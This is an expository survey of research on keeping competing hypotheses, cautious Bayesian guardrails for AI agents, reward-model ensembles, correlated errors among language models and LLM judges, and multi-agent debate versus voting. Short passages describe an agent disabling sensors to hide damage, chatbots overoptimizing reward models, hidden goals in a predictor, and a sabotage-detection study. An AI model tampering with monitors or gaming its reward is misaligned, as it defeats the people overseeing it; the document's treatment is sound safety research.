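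In the simulations in *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, agreement does harm mainly by making everyone run the same tests. The simulated scientists share their data and can also average their credences. When they always tested the option they believed was better, averaging made the group less likely to find the right one, because everyone ended up testing the same option. When each scientist instead had a 0.5% chance per round of testing the other option, groups that averaged did as well as groups that didn't. Making scientists slower to switch options only partly closed the gap. When they switched only after the other option had looked better for 50 rounds, groups of ten succeeded 93.1% of the time with averaging and 95.7% without.

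Zollman (2025), in his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity helps with hard problems and matters little for easy ones. He also reports several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work. He warns that preserving diversity delays consensus and that some ways of doing it can leave a community polarized. Left to themselves, people may also explore too little, because anyone who tries a worse option gets a worse result while the whole group benefits from the exploration.

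### A small chance of a large loss

These simulations treat mistakes as failures to learn, but in other settings trying the wrong option once can be disastrous. Suppose an AI agent is considering whether to delete some old files. Under hypothesis A, nobody needs them, and deleting them gains 1. Under hypothesis B, a payment system depends on them, and deleting them loses 100. The agent's credences are 0.95 in A and 0.05 in B, so the expected value of deleting the files is

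0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05.

Leaving the files alone is worth 0, so the agent should do that even though A is very probably true. An agent that has settled on A calculates that deletion is worth 1 and deletes the files. With these stakes, deletion is worthwhile only if the probability of B is below 1 in 101.

Now suppose the agent can run a check that always reveals whether the payment system uses the files, but running it subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. If A is true, the agent deletes the files and gains 1, and if B is true, it leaves them alone. The expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is higher than that of deleting the files or leaving them alone without checking. The agent that dropped B would not run the check, because it is already certain that A is true.

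For a single choice between fixed actions, the agent needs only the overall probability of harm, so it can average over its hypotheses and then discard them. To choose what to investigate, it needs the hypotheses themselves. Suppose the agent knows that 5% of deletions cause harm at random, for reasons no check can reveal. Deleting the files is then worth −4.05, as before. Now suppose instead that the agent is 90% confident that deletion is always safe and gives the other 10% to a hypothesis that it causes harm half the time. The average probability of harm is still 5%, and deletion is still worth −4.05. But a check that reveals which hypothesis is true would raise the value to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas with random failures the agent would lose 0.1 by checking. Because the average is the same in both cases, the agent can't use it to decide whether to run the check. The agent also needs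 the separate hypotheses to design a check, since a test is informative only if they predict different results.

### A cautious bound on harm

An expected-value calculation is only as good as its probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious rule for a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions. Suppose the members of a committee hold different theories, all compatible with the data, and one member is right but nobody knows which. Averaging their risk estimates can hide a correct warning. But the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's, so the committee is safe if it approves only actions that even its most worried member considers safe enough.

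Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail first drops the least plausible. It ranks the theories by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if

P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total probability of that theory and all more probable ones).

It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. Suppose there are three:

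| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The average chance of harm is 0.082, so a guardrail that compares the average with a limit of 0.1 approves the action. With α at 0.05, the cautious rule keeps all three theories, estimates the risk at 0.70 and blocks the action. With α at 0.2, it drops theory 3, estimates the risk at 0.02 and approves the action.

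Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, and so never underestimates the risk. This holds because the true theory generates the data, so the data rarely lower its probability by much. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

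This protection can require extreme caution. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. The guardrail then keeps some very improbable theories, and any one of them can block an action.

The simulated test was a gambling machine with ten levers that exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule, even though the true theory was always among the candidates. It also shows how risks accumulate, since an agent that accepts a 10% risk at every step has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

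The cautious rule has a stronger justification when data can't show which theory is right. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, no matter how much is collected. Their predictions differ if an agent disables the sensors and then does damage. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block tampering before it first happens.

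### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a whole AI system around uncertainty over theories. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

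A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Each additional bit needed to write it down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability.

According to Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training often allows a neural network to assign all its probability to one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If one of two such explanations implies that an action is harmful, a network that adopted the other will report no danger. A system that averages the two gives half the weight to the explanation that implies harm. Similarly, if an instruction to "clear out the old records" could mean deleting them or archiving them, the system can reject deletion because it would be harmful if archiving was meant, without first deciding which reading is correct.

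Computation is a serious obstacle, since no system can list every theory that fits the data. The 2025 proposal is to train neural networks to approximate the average, but according to the paper, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further. A component called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a mayor's letter calling a bridge safe is evidence that she made the claim, but the bridge's safety remains a hypothesis. Another component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor evaluates these and averages over them, so the system considers several hypotheses but reports one probability.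 It can also show the user the intermediate statements behind its answer. A guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't favour that pattern because it never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The theorem assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those training could produce. It covers hidden goals, but not misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the probabilities an ideal reasoner would derive from the data, so it offers no protection against hazards the data don't hint at.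 The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could also produce an agent with safety guarantees.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have tried a simpler form of cautious choice in training chatbots. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and a chatbot is then trained to get high scores. With enough training, the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well but that people wouldn't like, which researchers call overoptimization. One defense is to train several reward models and use the lowest score that any of them gives an answer. Suppose three models score a padded answer 9, 9 and 3, and a plain one 7, 6 and 6. Under this rule the plain answer scores higher, 6 against 3, even though the padded one has the higher average,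 7 against 6.3.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, greatly reduced overoptimization. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles helped but didn't eliminate the problem, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the later, shorter stage.

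Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models into one, which took less compute than running them all and was more reliable than an ordinary single model. But a merged model gives only one score, so developers can no longer use disagreement between models as a warning. The method also needs models that share pretraining, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

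### Missing hypotheses

If every reward model gives padded answers a high score, the lowest score is high too. The cautious bound has the same weakness, because its guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. When it isn't, a Bayesian system given independent samples of data moves towards the listed theories that best predict such data. These may still be badly wrong about a danger that the data don't cover. An agent that never considered hypothesis B will delete the files just as confidently as one that considered B and dropped it.

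Reserving some probability for dangers that nobody has described, as a precaution, can make an agent refuse harmless actions. If the agent assigns a 1% chance to an unknown loss of 100, an action that otherwise gains 1 is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent refuses it and every other action with the same stakes. No check could lower the 1%, because the agent has no specific danger to check for.

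Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories instead, much as people imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision. Even without a complete model of the company's software, an agent might consider the possibility that some program still reads the files, which would be enough for it to know what to check. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to derive safety bounds from such partial theories.

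## How often different models make the same mistakes

Voting or averaging across a panel of models helps most when the models make different mistakes. Researchers have found that models from different companies, though trained separately, make the same mistakes far more often than chance would produce. The size of the overlap depends on how researchers measure it, and some of it comes from faulty answer keys.

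### Measuring shared errors

The simplest way to measure shared mistakes is to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found an average of 60% among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard. On a second leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

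However, two models can match more often than random choice would predict just because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia, for example, will probably pick Sydney. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. The format of a test can also create patterns in the errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from differences in skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that it came from one small model.

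Another measure uses every question, including those the models got right. Raw agreement would exaggerate how similar accurate models are, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

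Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% and both would choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they would be expected to agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, that is 24 points above the expected rate, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.5. Independent models score 0. When models give probabilities, the measure uses those, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% don't count as opposed.

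### Stronger models share more errors

On both measures, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with only 2 points for coming from the same company. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more, at 7 to 8 points, but accuracy still had an effect. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy and was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

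Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' judgments of which of two replies was better with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The table gives the results for several panels on the same 400 pairs of replies.

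| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Effective number of votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The small models' errors had little in common with those of the stronger ones, so adding them doubled the effective number of votes. Yet the three strongest judges still did better without the small models. On a dataset about safety, however, the panel of eleven did best, at 71%. The three strongest were also right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

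Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the three datasets.

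Other panels have done better despite similar overlap in their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judges, made by giving models from several families different prompts, that checked data about products sold online. They were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems, which suggests that agreement is a more reliable sign of correctness in some subjects than in others.

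### Judges and teachers

Developers often use one model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. If the judge has no answer key, it will mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found the same bias towards similar models, whichever company made them. They had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models and measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and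 colleagues allowed for accuracy. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make the grading independent.

Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had already practiced the task. Across 15 tasks, the stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. The stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. Some of the improvement came from knowledge the stronger models had lacked. The weaker models answered some questions correctly that the stronger models missed even when trained on the true answers. When trained on the weaker models' answers instead, the stronger models got 42% of these questions right.

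Shared judgments can also affect people who deal with several organizations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not be entirely due to error, but applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have with independent rankings.

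### Forecast errors

A forecast's error is the probability the model gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. By the effective-votes formula, seven models with this correlation count as about 1.25 votes, and adding more models could not raise the total above 1.3. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

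That conclusion is too strong, because this measure counts the unpredictability of events as shared error. Suppose two forecasters use separate evidence about events that happen half the time. Each says either 70% or 30% and favors the correct outcome 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their guesses are both too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors correlate at 0.84. Seven such forecasters would count as only 1.2 votes, yet their majority would favor the correct outcome 87% of the time. The formula correctly implies that averaging their probabilities would barely reduce the squared error, but it doesn't show that they all know the same things. Better evidence of a shared flaw is that all three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

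Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing forecasts directly with each other. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's, but Grok 4 did not. The five forecasts in their best team came from four models, and Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, and that the right answer is usually among the models' answers but the group has no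 way to identify it.

The 98.4% is weak evidence of the group's legal knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat that average by almost ten points. It did worse than Gemini partly because models that were right less than 60% of the time counted as much as the best ones. Shared errors also lowered the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. Someone who already knew which model was best on Colombian law would have done better using it alone, but the vote was a better choice than a model picked at random.

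Shared failures on the hardest questions also had quite different causes. Some questions referred to a document the models never received, and one depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". One question contained an erroneous option, "thirty percent (10%)".

### Whether disagreement can improve a forecast

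In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probabilities from 15 models on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The main test used the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. A regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, better than any single model.

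The weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. They tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others', though with only 15 models that could be chance. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven also found that a formula using just two models did nearly as well, with a score of 0.243. Its forecast depends only on how much the two disagree, measured as Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's.

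These scores are less impressive than they look. The formula gives 50% when the two models agree and always stays between 27% and 73%, so it beats the overconfident average partly by being cautious. Douven also derived the formula from data that included 48 of the 94 test questions. Stronger evidence comes from a neural network that Douven trained only on the earlier questions. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the network gave the true one the higher probability 66% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance. So the models' differences contained useful information, but extracting it required past questions with known outcomes, and the gain over answering 50% every time was still small.

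### Faulty answer keys and open problems

If several models give the right answer but the answer key is wrong, researchers record a shared error. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 98 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in only eight.

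Even a few wrong labels can make accurate models' independent errors look correlated. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and 5% of the labels in a two-way comparison are wrong. Both judges will appear to be about 90% accurate, with errors that correlate at 0.45. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a panel based on the small open models. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but those models made so many real mistakes that a few false ones made little difference. The result can't be assumed to hold for GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals, which make fewer mistakes. Wrong labels could also explain part of why errors become more similar as accuracy rises, because they account for a larger share of recorded errors when models make fewer real ones.

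When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, their agreement can help find errors in the key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option against the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images. But such cases need checking by hand, because models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way, according to *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026). The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* were all marked wrong on six science questions. Their answers to two of these were correct but in an unexpected format. The others were real shared mistakes, such as giving energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

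None of these studies shows how often models would share mistakes on open problems. Benchmark questions have settled answers, and the models may all have been trained on the same textbooks. On an open problem, models might give different answers because there is no standard one to repeat, or they might all adopt the same mistaken assumption from the research literature. High benchmark scores don't settle this either. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged close to 90% on most of the corrected physics benchmarks, but when Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents fully solved none. Forecasting questions are closer to open problems because nobody knows the answers when they are asked, but researchers can count the mistakes once the outcomes are known.

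## Experiments on whether discussion among models improves answers

Voting and averaging use a panel's answers but ignore the reasons behind them, so they can't correct a mistake that most members share. Discussion might correct it, because a model that reads another's reasoning can find a wrong step in its own. In experiments, discussion usually beats asking one model once, but it often does no better than a vote on the panel's initial answers.

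### The standard protocol

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023. As *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Each panel member answers the question alone.
2. Each member receives the question again, along with the others' latest responses, and writes a new answer.
3. The panel repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote over the last answers decides the result.

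Papers call this multi-agent debate, although the members have no assigned sides and there is no judge. In some variants, each member sees only some of the others' responses, or one member combines all the responses.

### Discussion compared with a plain vote

Because the protocol ends in a vote, its advantage over a single model could come from the voting or from the discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these effects by also taking a vote before the discussion. They ran panels of five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and judging which of two replies people preferred. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

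| Model and test | One model | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of discussion | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, common-sense questions | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen, average of all seven | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama, average of all seven | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

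Voting scores higher on both averages, but much of its lead comes from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, Qwen scored about one point higher with two rounds of discussion than with voting, and Llama scored about one point lower. These differences are close to a tie because the test sets have only 126 to 300 questions.

Larger models gave similar results. A panel of Qwen2.5-32B models scored 94.0% on school mathematics after two rounds of discussion and 94.3% with a plain vote, while a single model scored 75.7%. After one round of discussion, three copies of GPT-4 scored within a percentage point of the vote on all four tests. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and programmer, helped in medicine, where they scored 84.2% after discussion and 82.4% with a vote. But on school mathematics, a panel that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after discussion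 and 93.7% with a vote.

Earlier papers had reported that discussion beat voting. Choi and colleagues suspect that part of that advantage came from the software that picks out the final answer from a model's reply. When they used the method from Du's work on school mathematics, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion may have come from replies that were easier for the software to read.

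### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of discussion. Each member keeps a count of the support for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the member will give that answer. In every round, the member adds one to an answer's count for each response it sees with that answer, including its own.

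Suppose a member has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then sees five responses, each of which is right with probability 0.6. On average three are right and two are wrong, so its expected belief is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

In any one discussion, the belief usually changes. If four of the five responses are right, it rises to 0.7, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. These changes cancel out on average, so the belief is what mathematicians call a martingale, as is a gambler's money in a fair game.

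The final vote can get worse even though the average belief stays the same. In this example, a vote among five such members is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% after one round. Accuracy falls because the members have all seen the same five responses and now tend to be wrong together.

The theorem assumes that each member's belief equals the average belief of the members whose responses it sees. Identical copies that all see each other's responses meet this condition. If a member with a belief of 0.6 instead sees five responses that are each right 80% of the time, its expected belief rises to (3 + 4)/10, or 0.7. But the stronger members also see that member's weaker responses, which lower their beliefs. Choi and colleagues show that when all members see each other's responses and start with equal total counts, the panel's average belief stays constant even if the members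 differ. Mixing different members therefore doesn't help by itself in this model.

The model's biggest simplification is leaving out the reasons for an answer. A member adds one to its count whether it reads a flawless proof or a guess.

Choi and colleagues also tracked the members' average accuracy after each round. In medicine, Qwen's stayed at about 80% through all five rounds, as the theorem predicts. But these figures start after the first exchange, and on arithmetic most of the change happened during that exchange. Qwen was right 81.4% of the time alone and only 54.0% after seeing the other responses once. On formal logic, its accuracy fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth. In both cases discussion made the members less accurate, which the theorem doesn't predict.

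### What could make discussion help

Discussion can raise the average belief if members give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones. One possible guide is confidence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each member gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the others take into account. If the member with counts of 3 and 2 sees three right responses and two wrong ones, and gives each right one a weight of 1.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.7, its belief becomes (3 + 3.6)/(5 + 3.6 + 1.4), or 0.66. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more often right. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the researchers trained them to give accurate scores and to use each other's.

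Their other change was to draw ten answers and begin the discussion with the five that differed most. With Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. But it can also turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three all differ from one another, only two of the starting five are right. The proof that variety helps assumes that a panel with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed.

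With both changes, Qwen's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions was 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a vote and 33.9% for ordinary discussion. On school mathematics it was 93.2%, compared with 90.8% and 84.7%. But on a broad test of 57 subjects, the combination beat the vote by only half a percentage point, and varied starting answers alone did worse than the vote. Confidence scores don't account for all of the gain, since models that began with varied answers and were trained only to pick the best one, without scores, reached 35.3% on the hard science questions.

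Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models to judge the reasoning they read. During training, a model solves a problem several times, then sees two of its own solutions and earns a reward if its next answer is right. The version that worked best pairs a solution that gives the model's most common answer with one that gives its second most common answer.

Liu and colleagues add this critique to the counting model. Suppose the member with counts of 3 and 2 adds one count based on its own assessment of the arguments, and on average puts 0.8 of it on the right answer. Its expected belief after the round is (3 + 3 + 0.8)/(5 + 5 + 1), or about 0.618. If it had put 0.6 on the right answer, matching its existing belief, it would have stayed at 0.6. Later rounds bring smaller gains because each adds to a larger total. The members' answers also become more alike,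 so the final vote corrects fewer errors. This fits the experiments, where accuracy on most tests rose in the early rounds and then fell.

The table compares a vote among five copies with the result after one round of discussion, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The ordinary models had trained on similar problems, but only by solving them alone.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: discussion | Critique training: vote | Critique training: discussion |
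|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from discussion, because the vote and the discussion in each pair use the same model. But discussion uses ten responses per question, five before the exchange and five after, while the vote uses five. When the trained Qwen3-8B answered 32 times without discussion, a vote over those answers beat the discussing panel on all three sets of competition problems, by 2 to 6 points. That vote used more than three times as many responses as the discussion, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better with the same number of responses.

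Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that discussion can beat a vote, which seems to contradict the martingale result. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain how both can be true in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Hu and colleagues model each response as evidence about a hidden concept that determines the correct answer. They assume that the responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one member starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other.

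Suppose two answers start out equally likely. Four responses each favor the wrong one by a factor of 1.5, while the fifth contains a derivation that is 20 times as likely under the right one. A vote would go four to one for the wrong answer, but a Bayesian who reads all five responses would favor the right one by 20 to 1.5⁴, or about 4 to 1.

The theorems differ because a strong argument can outweigh several weak ones in Hu's model, while every response counts equally in Choi and colleagues' model. Which theorem better describes a real panel depends on whether its members can recognize a good argument. Hu's independence assumption is also doubtful for copies of the same AI model, which often share mistakes.

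### Mixed panels and clones

The most favorable results come from panels of different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted an experiment designed for people to three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. One copy of each then joined a simulated chat room, where they wrote messages of around seven words and tried to agree within ten rounds. A model saw another's first answer only if the other model mentioned it in the chat. In most of the studies, each model then gave a final answer privately, which could differ from the consensus.

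In the estimation study, models looked at photographs of 14 jars and guessed how many plastic disks each held. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The researchers measured each error as the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true number. The average of a group's three initial estimates had an error of 0.195, and the consensus after discussion had an error of 0.164. The average was therefore typically off by a factor of about 2.8 and the consensus by about 2.5, so the groups improved but remained poor at the task. Estimates also improved when models saw only each other's numbers, but by less than after a conversation.

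In the peer review study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Human reviewers had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The groups' agreed ratings predicted these decisions slightly better than the average of their opening ratings. For 82 of the papers, the models' private ratings after the discussion exactly matched the agreed ratings. The human decisions are an unreliable measure of a paper's quality, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data.

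In the forecasting study, models predicted 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup in advance. Combining the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than averaging the separate forecasts in 31 of the events. The combined forecasts' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the betting market Polymarket, although the models knew only the teams' names and what they had learned in training. However, 44 events are too few to rule out a modest difference. The market's favorites won 35 of the events, so a group would often have scored better just by becoming more confident in the favorite. The remaining study, in which models looked for sabotage in another AI agent's work, also found that discussion helped.

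Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar study and part of the peer review study with groups of three copies of the same model. Discussion did not make any of these groups more accurate than the average of its members' opening answers. This matches what Choi and colleagues found with copies, despite the different tasks and the chat format.

Mixed groups may have learned which member to follow, since they can't have gained just by moving to their average. Gemini was the best of the three models at counting disks, so a group that gave its estimates extra weight would have beaten an equal average. A group of three copies of the same model couldn't gain this way because it has no better member to follow.

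Averaging Gemini's own estimates for the jars, without discussion, was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus. Gemini also did better than the mixed groups at forecasting, and Claude did better than them at peer review. Because the best model varied by task, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues recommend mixed discussion when nobody knows in advance which model to trust. Someone who has past questions with known answers could instead test the models on them and use the best one.

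### Small models that check answers

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that juries of different models were barely more accurate than the best single judge. They tested 16 small models as judges that decide whether another model's solution is correct by comparing it to a reference answer. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then formed every possible jury of three from the top five judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points. They attribute the small gain to the judges making mostly the same mistakes.

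Discussion lowered accuracy in every setup tested. Three judges gave verdicts, criticized each other's verdicts, and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed after that, the majority decided.

| Panel | Accuracy after discussion | Change from its best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | −0.69 points |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | −0.77 points |
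| Best panel of different models | 84.52% | −3.29 points |

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that was right can adopt another judge's confident but wrong verdict.

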